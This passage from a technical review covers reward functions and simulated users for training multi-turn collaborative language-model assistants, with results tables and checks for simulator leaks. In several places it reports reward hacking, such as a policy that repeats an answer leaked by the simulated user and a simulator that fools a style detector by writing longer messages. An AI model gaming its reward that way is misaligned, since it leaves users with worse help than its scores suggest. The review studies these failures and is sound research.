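Here *r*ₖ is the response's score on that part, μₖ and σₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and *w*ₖ is the weight. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes much the same method and proves that if the parts are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the result, where *K* is the number of parts. With three parts, that is about 0.58.

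*RVPO* (2026) replaces the sum of a response's scores with a soft minimum, which gives the lowest score the most weight. If a response scores one standard deviation above average on one part of the reward, average on the second and one below on the third, the third gets about two thirds of the weight at a moderate setting.

Rescaling can amplify noise. If the BLEU scores in a group differ only by chance, dividing by their small standard deviation gives those differences as much weight as real differences in the other parts of the reward. This could happen often with three continuations per response.

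### Charging for the user's effort

The method in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, CToM for short, has no engagement score. Its reward is the task score minus 0.01 times a cost:

cost = 0.5 × *n*/*N* + 0.1 × min(1, *u*/*U*) + 0.4 × min(1, *a*/*A*)

The user sends *n* messages out of a maximum of *N*, which is four for mathematics and six for code and writing. The user also writes *u* tokens and reads *a* tokens, with task-dependent limits *U* and *A*. Half the penalty depends on the number of turns. The token limits cause the same problem as CollabLLM's limits. For writing, *A* is 900 tokens for the whole conversation, but the trained model's conversations average 960.

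The penalty for effort is at most a hundredth of the reward for solving a problem, but it still affects training because GRPO standardizes rewards. The program runs four conversations on the same task and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all four solve a mathematics problem, they differ only in effort, and the division makes those differences as large as the gap between success and failure would otherwise be. With about 80% of problems solved, this happens in at least 40% of groups. The penalty therefore breaks ties among equally good conversations. As a side effect, the quickest failure gets the best score when all four fail.

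At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft the user saw. After writing a draft, it predicts the user's reply and uses fixed rules to check the prediction for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong". If it finds one, it revises the draft, up to three times. During training, alongside GRPO, the assistant learns to predict replies by ordinary imitation of the simulated user's real ones. For drafts the assistant discarded, the program asks the simulated user afterwards how it would have replied, and the assistant learns from those replies too.

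The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the larger Qwen3-32B simulating the user. The writing scores measure word overlap with a reference article, so they have the same weakness as BLEU.

| Version | Mathematics | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with the same reward, plain prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
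| CToM without the effort cost | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| CToM without training on replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM with neither | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |

The improvement over plain GRPO is fairly convincing for mathematics, but for code it is smaller than the standard error of about 3 points. Training on the user's replies helped in all six comparisons, with and without the effort penalty, which is better evidence than any single number in the table.

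Removing the effort cost raised all three scores, but the assistant then showed the user 15% to 61% more text, and every writing conversation ran to the six-turn limit. Full CToM needed 22% fewer user replies for code and 19% fewer for writing than the version with neither feature.

The second row shows that a sensible reward doesn't guarantee collaboration. Plain GRPO used the same reward, yet its coding and writing conversations ended after the first draft, before the user could give feedback. These conversations required little from the user, and a developer who looked only at turns and tokens would have called them efficient.

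CToM's results on asking questions bear most directly on the engagement score. After training, questions made up none of the assistant's actions in mathematics, 3% in code and 33% in writing. This makes sense, since a mathematics problem is fully stated, while a request for an article leaves most things open. Adding a bonus for varied choices of action, to test whether the model had merely stopped exploring, raised the share of questions to 22%, 21% and 46% and lowered the scores by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points. Without training on replies, the bonus again raised the share of questions and lowered the scores in all three tasks.

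This is good evidence against rewarding questions for their own sake, but it doesn't measure the harm exactly. The bonus encouraged variety in general, and in mathematics it raised the share of early submissions from 2.4% to 9.6%, which may explain part of the loss. The drop in writing is within the margin of error. All the users were simulated, and the paper calls a study with people the most important next step.

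### Helping users find out what they want

CollabLLM and CToM assume that the user has a definite goal and could describe it if asked. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from users who haven't worked out their goal yet. In its example, someone wants a personal essay with a "unique" tone but doesn't know which tone, so asking doesn't help. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realizes that the essay should be restrained but still personal.

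The simulated user has a hidden tree of wishes that run from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. A language model builds the tree by listing the features of an existing story, article or drawing and making them gradually vaguer. At first the user is aware of only a few general wishes and can ask only for those. A more specific wish becomes available when the assistant suggests it or shows an example that satisfies it. A near miss can also help, as when a story about a dog makes the user realize that it should be about a cat.

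The reward for a response is the number of wishes it uncovers, minus a penalty for length:

reward = newly discovered wishes − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − τ), 1)

The length penalty ignores the first τ tokens, with τ set to 250 or 500 depending on the training method. Because the penalty can't exceed 1, a response that uncovers at least one wish never gets a negative reward. Kim and colleagues also tried dividing the number of discoveries by the number of wishes still hidden. The length penalty then cancelled out the gains, and the rewards became unstable in later turns as fewer wishes remained.

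Like a next-turn reward, this reward scores one response at a time without sampling continuations, so it needs much less computation than methods that sample them. But it also uses the simulator's record of what the user has realized, which an ordinary judge can't see. The discoveries from each turn add up to the total for the conversation, so each turn gets a share of the final outcome. However, a response that only helps lead to a later discovery gets no credit. The count also gives equal weight to each of the user's wishes, of which a typical item has about 27, so the fill color of one shape in a drawing counts as much as what the drawing shows.

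The trained models had higher discovery scores in most tests. Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 in creative writing, compared with 39.0 for the same model with a suitable prompt. Its score rose from 41.3 to 48.2 in technical writing and from 47.0 to 48.9 in drawing. Llama-3.1-8B improved in creative writing and drawing but not in technical writing. CollabLLM's model did slightly worse than untrained Llama on all three, mainly because it asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This is not surprising, since Kim and colleagues built their simulator on the assumption that users can't answer such questions. The stronger evidence is that their model also did better on CollabLLM's own document task, with a BLEU of 0.274, compared with 0.214 for CollabLLM and 0.239 for untrained Llama.

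The same experiments show that interactivity can be a poor measure of progress. In creative writing, the Llama model trained by SFT alone scored 92.3 on interactivity and 40.7 on discovery. With SFT followed by DPO, interactivity was much lower, at 32.9, but discovery was slightly higher, at 42.4. For Qwen3-8B, SFT raised interactivity from 36.2 to 90.4 and barely changed discovery. The models trained by SFT alone had learned to offer options and questions at nearly every turn without settling on anything. A reward that included the judge's grade at full weight would have strongly favored them.

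The length penalty had little effect in this setting. Without it, the average discovery score for Qwen3-8B rose from 46.6 to 48.7, and the text grew by only 2%. This comparison is rough because both versions learned from the same conversations and differed only in which response ranked higher at each turn.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. The conversations support one assumption behind the reward, that people rarely give up a preference once they have discovered it, since only four of the 75 people clearly reversed one.

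### Separating scientific rigor from good conversation

Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026), in *CollabSciReM*, trained assistants for researchers who are planning a study. They argue that a general reward like CollabLLM's teaches a model to be brief at the expense of sound methods and reasons. Their reward splits quality into more parts:

| Group | Parts and weights |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Accuracy 1.3, completeness 0.9, clarity 0.4, interactivity 0.3 |
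| Scientific rigor | Justification 0.8, logical flow 0.6, novelty 0.3 |
| Structure | Format 0.2, length −0.0004 per token |

A language model, GPT-5-mini, grades eight of the nine parts, all except length. It scores accuracy as 0 or 1 and the other seven as 0, 0.5 or 1. If it grades fluent answers more generously, several of these scores probably rise together, so the reward may depend more on the model's overall impression of an answer than one would expect from the separate weights.

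Gaddipati and colleagues generated 8,620 conversations from 700 research questions and the methods that published papers used to answer them. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on this data, once with their own science reward and once with a general reward based on accuracy, interactivity and length. A judge from a different model family then compared conversations about 300 other papers. It preferred the version trained with the science reward for all four models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the win rate was 65.3% with responses of equal length, so length can't explain that result. However, the same judge preferred the original model, without this training, in three of the four cases. Those original models wrote 1.6 to 3.1 times as much. The judge may have favored length itself, or the longer responses may have had more substance.

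Results on standard tests were mixed. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.7%. With the general reward, it reached 30.0%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from stating answers in a form that the grading program can read. On MINT, which tests problem solving with tools over several turns, Llama fell from 47.1% to 36.9%, while Qwen rose from 66.1% to 69.6%.

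The team also removed each group of parts in turn from Llama's reward. Without the rigor group, accuracy on GPQA fell to 29.6%, and the average grade on a set of 20 science and mathematics conversations fell from 7.15 to 6.81. These changes are only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Without the structure group, responses to GPQA grew from about 600 tokens to nearly 2,000, and accuracy fell to 23.1%. On GPQA, the length penalty mattered much more than the parts about science.

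Two further tests concern the weights. In the first, the team multiplied all the weights by 0.7. This can't change which of two conversations scores higher, and the training method uses only that ranking, so the test shows how much results vary when training is repeated. Most results barely changed, which the paper takes as a sign of robustness, but those on MINT moved by 5 points. In the second, the team gave the general reward the weights from the science reward, which presumably meant 1.3 for accuracy instead of 1, 0.3 for interactivity instead of 0.5, and a slightly smaller length penalty. Accuracy on GPQA dropped from 30.0% to 22.7% and responses became almost three times as long, so fairly small changes in relative weight can evidently undo most of what a reward achieves.

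In a blind study, 25 people with graduate degrees talked to three versions of Llama. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the science version 0.56 points higher for novelty than a version trained only on accuracy and interactivity. They also found no invented facts in 52% of the science version's responses, compared with 44% for the accuracy-and-interactivity version and 40% for the untrained model. The accuracy-and-interactivity version had no length penalty, so it's unclear how much of its difference from the science version came from the science parts and how much from brevity.

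### Choosing the parts and weights for a new task

A developer first has to decide what counts as a finished task. Tests or a checklist of the user's requirements are better than similarity to a single reference text, because any good solution can pass them. A developer who has only example documents can turn them into checklists, as Kim and colleagues did with their trees.

It then helps to express the weights as a trade that a user would recognize, such as how much extra text would cancel out one success. The designs above differ widely on this:

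| Design | One success | Text that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, code and mathematics | A solved task | 2,000 tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | One discovered wish | 1,000 tokens beyond the free allowance |
| Gaddipati and colleagues | An accurate conversation | 3,250 tokens |
| *Collaborative Theory of Mind* | A solved mathematics problem | No amount |

For most tasks, the last row is the safest starting point, since few users would trade a working program for a shorter conversation. A small weight on effort still has an effect if the training method compares responses within a group. Any cap on the length penalty should take effect only at lengths well above that of a typical conversation.

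The case for an engagement score is weaker. If the window is long enough to include the benefit of a good question, the task score already rewards asking it, and CToM did not use a separate engagement score. A developer who still wants one, perhaps because the window is short, could start with a weight of 0.1 and check whether task scores fall. Emotional support is an exception because the quality of the conversation is much of the goal. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) scores comfort and practical guidance separately and changes the weights from turn to turn as the user's needs change.

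Before training, one can score about a hundred pairs of responses and record each part of the reward separately. Multiplying each part's standard deviation by its weight shows how much it influences the total. A more direct test is to leave out one part at a time and count how many pairs change order. If removing the judge's grade reverses a third of the pairs and removing the task score reverses almost none, the model will mostly learn to raise the judge's grade. The check is worth repeating during training because the spread of each part changes as the policy improves. For instance, once nearly every conversation succeeds, the task score hardly varies and the smaller parts determine the ranking.

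## Building and checking the simulated user

A multiturn-aware reward depends on what the simulated user writes in each continuation. CollabLLM prompts GPT-4o-mini, a general model, to play the user, with no further training. Before writing each message, the model receives a short description of the task, the conversation so far and the user's goal, which is either the complete request or a reference answer, such as the finished article.

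Wu and colleagues prompt the model to write like a person who wants to put in little effort. Its early requests should be vague or incomplete, so that the assistant has to ask for the rest. It should occasionally misspell a word, give a wrong date or ask an unclear question, and it should miss errors that a user with its level of knowledge would miss. It must not copy the goal into its messages. The model first summarizes the assistant's current answer, then writes down its thoughts about what to say next, and then writes the message. The assistant receives only the message.

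The simulated user ends the conversation by writing the same stop signal whether it is satisfied or has given up. The conversation-level reward therefore has to measure success separately.

The hardest choice is how much information to give the simulator. With the reference answer, it can recognize a wrong answer and object, but it may also give the right one away. Withholding the reference prevents that leak, but the simulator may then accept a wrong answer. A reasonable compromise is to give it what a real user would know, such as the requirements for a program without the reference code, or a homework problem without the solution. The grading program can still use the reference answer. Laban and colleagues' rule that the simulator reveal at most one piece of the instruction per turn also limits leaks.

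### How leaks and easy approval distort the reward

In the earlier two-turn example, where a guess was right 20% of the time, guessing led to correct code in 40% of conversations, and asking first did so in 90%. If the simulated user instead responds to a wrong guess by listing every requirement at once, the assistant knows as much as if it had asked, and its repairs succeed 90% of the time. Guessing then leads to correct code in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92% of conversations, slightly more than asking. The policy learns to guess, which works badly with people who complain about one thing at a time.

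A leaked reference answer is worse because, in mathematics, the policy could earn full marks by asking the simulated user what they think the answer is and repeating it.

A simulated user that approves bad work does less damage if tests decide whether the task succeeded, because a wrong function still fails them. But its approval ends the conversation early, which reduces the length penalty, and gives the LLM judge a transcript in which the user seems satisfied. The policy also gets no practice repairing its mistakes. If the reward depends on the user's approval, a confident wrong answer can get as much reward as a correct one. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes prompted simulators as accepting incorrect work and revealing the correct answer too soon.

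A simulated user who is too patient causes the opposite error. Suppose half of real users answer the assistant's questions, while the rest tell it to just pick something, and its guess is then right 20% of the time. Asking first then leads to correct code after one further turn in 55% of conversations, compared with 90% if every user answered. A simulated user who always answers therefore makes asking look 50 points better than guessing, when the difference with real users is 15 points.

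Training only compares responses, so an error in the simulated user does harm only if it changes some responses' scores more than others. A simulated user that leaks information a real user wouldn't volunteer inflates the scores of responses that guess what the user wants. Too much patience has the same effect on responses that ask questions.

Simulated users can greatly distort an agent's measured success rate. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, which tests how well an agent uses tools to carry out a user's requests. The same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the user. With two small general models as users, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users.

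Even strong models can be much less or much more cooperative than the real users they simulate. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service conversations in which 51% of real users eventually gave the merchant their contact details. The figure was 5.8% when Claude-4.5-Sonnet played the customer and 79.7% when Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did. A developer therefore has to measure which way a prompted simulator errs before correcting for it.

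### Assistants that differ only in their training simulator

The most direct evidence on what this does to a trained assistant comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges and the same training method, and changed only the simulated user. In the main comparison, all four simulators use the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

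- Plain role-play uses CollabLLM's prompt, with a short summary of the user's intent in place of the full goal.
- Role-play with real openings takes the first message from a recorded conversation and generates the rest.
- Role-play with personas also starts from a real message, and adds a randomly chosen instruction, for example to be impatient, make typing errors or ask side questions.
- The fine-tuned simulator starts from a real message too, but its model has been trained on the user's side of recorded conversations.

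The recordings come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT models. During fine-tuning, the model receives the intent summary and the conversation so far, and learns to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation. Suh and colleagues used about 269,000 conversations. Fine-tuning took 120 GPU-hours, compared with about 600 for training one assistant, so a fine-tuned simulator adds relatively little to the total compute if suitable recordings exist.

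When personas vary, all the responses in a comparison must be tested with the same one. Otherwise a response may score lower only because its simulated user was less patient. Suh and colleagues gave all the conversations in a GRPO group the same persona for this reason, and the same rule applies to pairs of responses in DPO.

#### The study with people

In the user study, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They talked to two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. At each turn they saw both responses side by side, chose one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants. Ties counted as half a win.

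| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator produced no measurable benefit for people, although the assistant's reward rose a lot. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the context, but some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, but often called it stiff and full of bullet points.

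The fine-tuned simulator started from real messages, while the plain role-play simulator generated its own, so the study with people doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of realistic openings. The study also measured which response people preferred at each point in a shared conversation, rather than giving each assistant its own conversation and comparing the finished texts. It therefore didn't test whether an assistant's early questions improved the finished text, which is the kind of effect a multiturn-aware reward is meant to capture.

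#### Results on recorded tasks

The automatic tests separate the two effects. WildBench is an existing benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations that are not in the public WildChat release. The assistant reads the conversation up to the user's last message and writes one response. Three LLM judges that were not used in training then check the response against a list of about eleven requirements.

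| Training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The fine-tuned simulator outperforms plain role-play by 7.9 points, and real openings alone account for 3.0 of those points. Real openings are also the easiest improvement to make, since a developer needs only a collection of first messages. The simulators ranked in the same order when training started from an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters.

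Training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of plain role-play raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. But each test allows only one response, so it would also not show any benefit from asking better questions earlier.

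The assistant in the last row of the table learned from a next-turn reward, with a judge grading its responses to recorded conversation histories. On WildBench, it beat all three assistants trained with role-playing simulators and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It had an advantage there because WildBench, like its training, consists of single responses to recorded histories. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. Even so, rewarding whole conversations with an unrealistic user gave worse results on WildBench than rewarding single responses to real users.

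#### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that weren't used to train it. The scores below are judges' grades from 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, named after its training simulator, and each row is the simulator that played the user in the test. The newer fine-tuned simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini.

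| User in the test | Untrained | Plain role-play | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Newer fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The first row shows why testing with the training simulator is misleading. In that row, the assistants trained with plain role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator are practically tied, whereas they are almost ten points apart when tested with the newer fine-tuned simulator. The gap between the fine-tuned and real-opening assistants also widened in later turns, but only when the fine-tuned simulator played the user.

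The table also shows a limit of this kind of test. Training with plain role-play raised the score by 12 points even with the fine-tuned simulators as users, yet people saw no improvement. The same two judges supplied both the training reward and the grades, so part of the increase may come from the assistant learning to suit those judges. Swapping the simulator helps to rank assistants, but it doesn't measure how much they have improved for people.

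#### Whether a larger model is a better user

Suh and colleagues then varied the size of the simulator's model, using the persona version for role-play.

| Simulator's model | Type | Requirements met on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role-play | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Role-play | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Role-play | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuned | 61.5% |
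| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 64.8% |

Their conclusion that size helps fine-tuned simulators but not role-playing ones is slightly too strong. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the role-playing 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 user beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which narrowly excludes a tie. Fine-tuning clearly mattered more than size. The smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as a role-playing model more than four times its size.

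#### What this implies for multiturn-aware rewards

All the assistants trained with simulators learned from a whole-conversation reward, so the results may not apply to multiturn-aware rewards. One reason they might not is that with a window of two turns, the simulator writes only two messages before grading, so its errors have less time to build up. If the history comes from a real conversation, everything before those two messages is realistic. Suh and colleagues propose short simulations from points in real conversations as a remedy, which is close to what CollabLLM's reward computes.

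On the other hand, a multiturn-aware reward ranks individual responses by how the simulated user reacts to them, so the simulator's habits, such as answering every question, directly affect the ranking. CollabLLM also gives the simulator a much more detailed goal, so it has more information to leak. Wu and colleagues' own study with people had more favorable results than this one, so their prompt may still be able to produce a useful assistant. But a rising reward with a role-playing simulator is poor evidence that people will benefit.

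### How simulator errors add up

Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far results with simulated users can differ from results with real ones:

|*J*(real) − *J*(sim)| ≤ *R*max × Σ (*H* − *i*) δ*ᵢ*, summed over *i* = 0, …, *H* − 1

Here *J* is the average total reward that one fixed assistant earns, *H* is the number of turns, and the reward in any one turn lies between −*R*max and *R*max. The simulator's error in turn *i*, δ*ᵢ*, is the sum, over every message the user could send, of the absolute difference between the real user's probability of sending it and the simulator's. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the two never send the same message. An error of 0.1 means that 5% of the simulator's probability is on the wrong messages.

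An error in the first turn changes the history for every later turn, so it can affect all the rewards that follow. An error in the last turn can affect only one. For five turns with an error of 0.1 each, the limit is

0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5 times *R*max.

For ten turns the limit is 5.5 times *R*max, so doubling the length almost quadruples it. Wang and colleagues give this quadratic growth as a reason for improving the simulator.

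The growth is only linear if the conversation receives a single reward at the end. Each error can then affect only that reward, so the limit is the sum of the errors times *R*max. With an error of 0.1 per turn, that is 0.5 *R*max for five turns and 1.0 *R*max for ten. The linear limit applies to Wang and colleagues' experiments, which use a single reward at the end. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, as a success rate does, the limit halves, because the formula allows for rewards from −*R*max to *R*max. A success rate from five-turn simulations could therefore be wrong by up to 25 percentage points.

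The same reasoning applies to CollabLLM's reward, which also comes once, at the end of the window. With two simulated messages, the errors add up to 0.2. The reward runs from −1 to 2, so half its range is 1.5, and a response's score can be off by up to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. In CollabLLM's programming data, the average gap between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked response was 0.29. In the worst case, a simulator that is right 95% of the time could produce a gap of that size between two equally good responses.

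Real errors will usually do less harm, since many unrealistic messages don't change the outcome. Measuring δ for free text is also practically impossible. A simulator that gives the same answers as a real user but always words them differently has an error of 2, the maximum. The formula is useful for seeing how errors build up with length, but not for predicting the error of a particular simulator. It also assumes a fixed assistant, but training changes the assistant and may lead it into conversations that the simulator simulates badly.

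### An experiment with a copied simulator

Wang and colleagues tested their approach on CollabLLM's document and mathematics tasks, with the small model Gemma-3-4B as the assistant. Their "calibrated" version uses GRPO with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulated user, and the "naive" version uses the same model prompted without fine-tuning. In both, the assistant trains by holding full conversations with the simulated user and receives one reward at the end, based on either BLEU or whether the answer is correct. A third version learns from fixed conversation histories. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

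| Training | Documents (BLEU) | Tokens | Mathematics (% correct) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 1,760 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2,380 | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 1,630 |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 1,630 |
| Naive simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 1,970 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 1,860 |

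The clearest result is that training with the naive simulator made the assistant worse on document tasks. BLEU fell from 32.2 to 26.1 and conversations became 62% longer, so the assistant did worse on the measure that training rewarded. In mathematics, accuracy rose by seven points with the same simulator. This fits Suh and colleagues' finding that the choice of simulator matters most for open-ended writing.

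The calibrated simulator's advantage over the other methods is less certain. Its 0.8-point lead over fixed histories for documents and its 2.2-point lead over the naive simulator in mathematics are both smaller than the variation between runs.

The calibrated simulator learned to imitate another model, although the paper describes it as aligned with human behavior. Its training data came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, which played the user in 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 document conversations, following a prompt very similar to CollabLLM's. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that practicing with an imitation of the test user helps an assistant with that test user, particularly in writing, but it provides no evidence about whether the practice helps with people.

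Wang and colleagues tested CollabLLM with Wu and colleagues' code, but only using offline DPO, in which the policy learns from pairs generated in advance. The gain was small for documents and zero for mathematics. This is a reason for caution about offline training with a different base model, but it doesn't test the versions in which the policy generates fresh responses. The comparison with GRPO changes both the reward and the training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

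### Newer ways to train a simulator

Fine-tuning on recorded messages makes a simulator sound like a user, but doesn't ensure that it pursues a particular goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They called a simulated conversation valid if the simulated user covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended the conversation explicitly, avoided basic errors such as repeating itself, and wrote messages that at least one of three detectors classified as human. Only 14.1% of conversations with Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator were valid. GPT-5.6-Sol, given only a prompt, covered the requirements well but passed the detectors 10.2% of the time.

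This matters for CollabLLM's tasks, which give the user a detailed goal. If the simulated user who wants the tokenizer function leaves before mentioning capital letters, even a good assistant fails the tests. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a one-line summary was enough because the judges graded general helpfulness. A developer therefore can't assume that replacing a role-playing simulator with a fine-tuned one will improve the reward.

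Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time. They trained it by applying reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model, with rewards for coverage, natural style and stopping at the right time. A small detector model scored the style. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps. UserLM-2.0 had an advantage in the comparison because its training rewards resemble the definition of a valid conversation, but more than half of its conversations still failed.

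A related method uses an LLM judge as the detector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show the judge a real reply and a generated one, along with earlier messages by the same person, and ask which the person wrote. The judge's score, *s*, runs from 1 (certainly the real reply) to 7 (certainly the generated one), and the reward is

(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

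Because of the cap at 5, the simulator gains nothing by seeming more human than a real person, a form of reward hacking the team had seen in early experiments. The team then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. They picked the generated one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so a higher rate doesn't mean more realism. Plain fine-tuning reached 49% in chat and 41% on Reddit, so in chat it was already about as hard to detect as possible. The study tested only single messages and didn't use the simulator to train an assistant.

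A simulated user can sound human without making the decisions a human would. In the customer-service data behind TRACER, annotators identified the real conversation only 62% of the time when the simulator had been trained with fine-tuning alone. Yet just 12% of its simulated customers left their contact details, compared with 51% of real ones. Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewards the simulator for matching, turn by turn, the interest of the real customer in the same situation, even if the conversation moves faster or slower. It also rewards ending with the same level of interest. The share leaving their details rose to 50.5%, and annotators could no longer tell simulated conversations from real ones.

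In the test most relevant to reward functions, seven assistants talked to TRACER and to people playing customers. The two rankings of the assistants by success agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.955. The people were acting, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with real customers, and seven assistants are too few to show much about small differences between assistants. Using TRACER to train assistants remains future work.

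MIMESIS builds a user simulator and also trains agents with it. Phan and colleagues fine-tuned 4- and 9-billion-parameter models on human conversations, some of which include the users' own accounts of why they wrote each message. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models 13 difficult behaviors, such as keeping a criterion hidden, changing the requirements or refusing to clarify. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones, the larger model scored 94.0 and the best frontier model scored 80.6.

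The team then used the same method to train two agents, one with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS as the user and the other with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents with nine other simulators in eight environments. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Adding a training signal based on the simulated user's private thoughts about each response raised its average to 31.1. However, all nine test users were simulated, and Suh and colleagues found that such gains don't always carry over to people.

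Among these studies, only Suh and colleagues' had people try assistants trained with different simulators. People preferred the assistant trained with the simple fine-tuned simulator, so that simulator is the best-supported choice for open-ended writing. For tasks with detailed requirements, a prompted model that starts from real messages may still be the practical option if it passes some checks.

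### Checks before training

The easiest way to check for verbatim leaks is to generate about a hundred conversations and search the user's messages for the reference answer or long runs of words from the goal. Paraphrased leaks need a different test, in which the assistant only replies "Can you tell me more?" After two turns, a separate model tries to complete the task from the transcript. If it succeeds almost as often as it does with the full request, the simulated user reveals too much.

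To test whether the simulated user approves answers too easily, one can insert answers known to be wrong and count how often the user ends the conversation satisfied, then do the same with correct answers. The two rates should differ clearly and ideally match those of real users. The rate for wrong answers doesn't have to be zero, because real users miss mistakes too.

A simulator can be checked against recorded conversations by having it write the user's next message at each point and comparing that with what the person wrote. Suh and colleagues tried nine such comparisons. How well the simulator matched real users in meaning, spread of message lengths and decisions to stop roughly tracked how good the resulting assistant was, while matches in word length and capitalization did not. Role-playing simulators almost never stopped when the real person did. In a multiturn-aware reward, this adds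 unnecessary turns to continuations that should have ended, which increases their length penalty. For rewards that depend on asking questions, counting how often real and simulated users answer them is also useful.

The most informative check is to have the untrained assistant complete the same tasks with about a hundred people and with the simulator, then compare the success rates. With a hundred conversations, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a gap like the 20 points that Phan and colleagues found. If the assistant succeeds much more often with the simulator, the developer can make the simulator reveal less per turn or answer fewer questions, then test again on new tasks.

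Finally, one can check whether the ranking of responses depends on the simulator. The earlier test for sampling noise scores about a hundred pairs of responses twice. A third round scores the same pairs using a simulator from a different model family. If 15 pairs change order between the first two rounds and 40 do with the other simulator, the choice of simulator affects the reward more than sampling noise does. Reading the pairs that changed order usually shows which difference in behavior is responsible, such as one simulator answering questions that the other ignores.

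## When a language model's score is part of the reward

After the simulated user and the policy finish a continuation, an LLM judge does at least part of the grading in most designs. CollabLLM uses a judge to score interactivity and, in mathematics, correctness. In Suh and colleagues' experiments with user simulators, judges supplied the entire reward.

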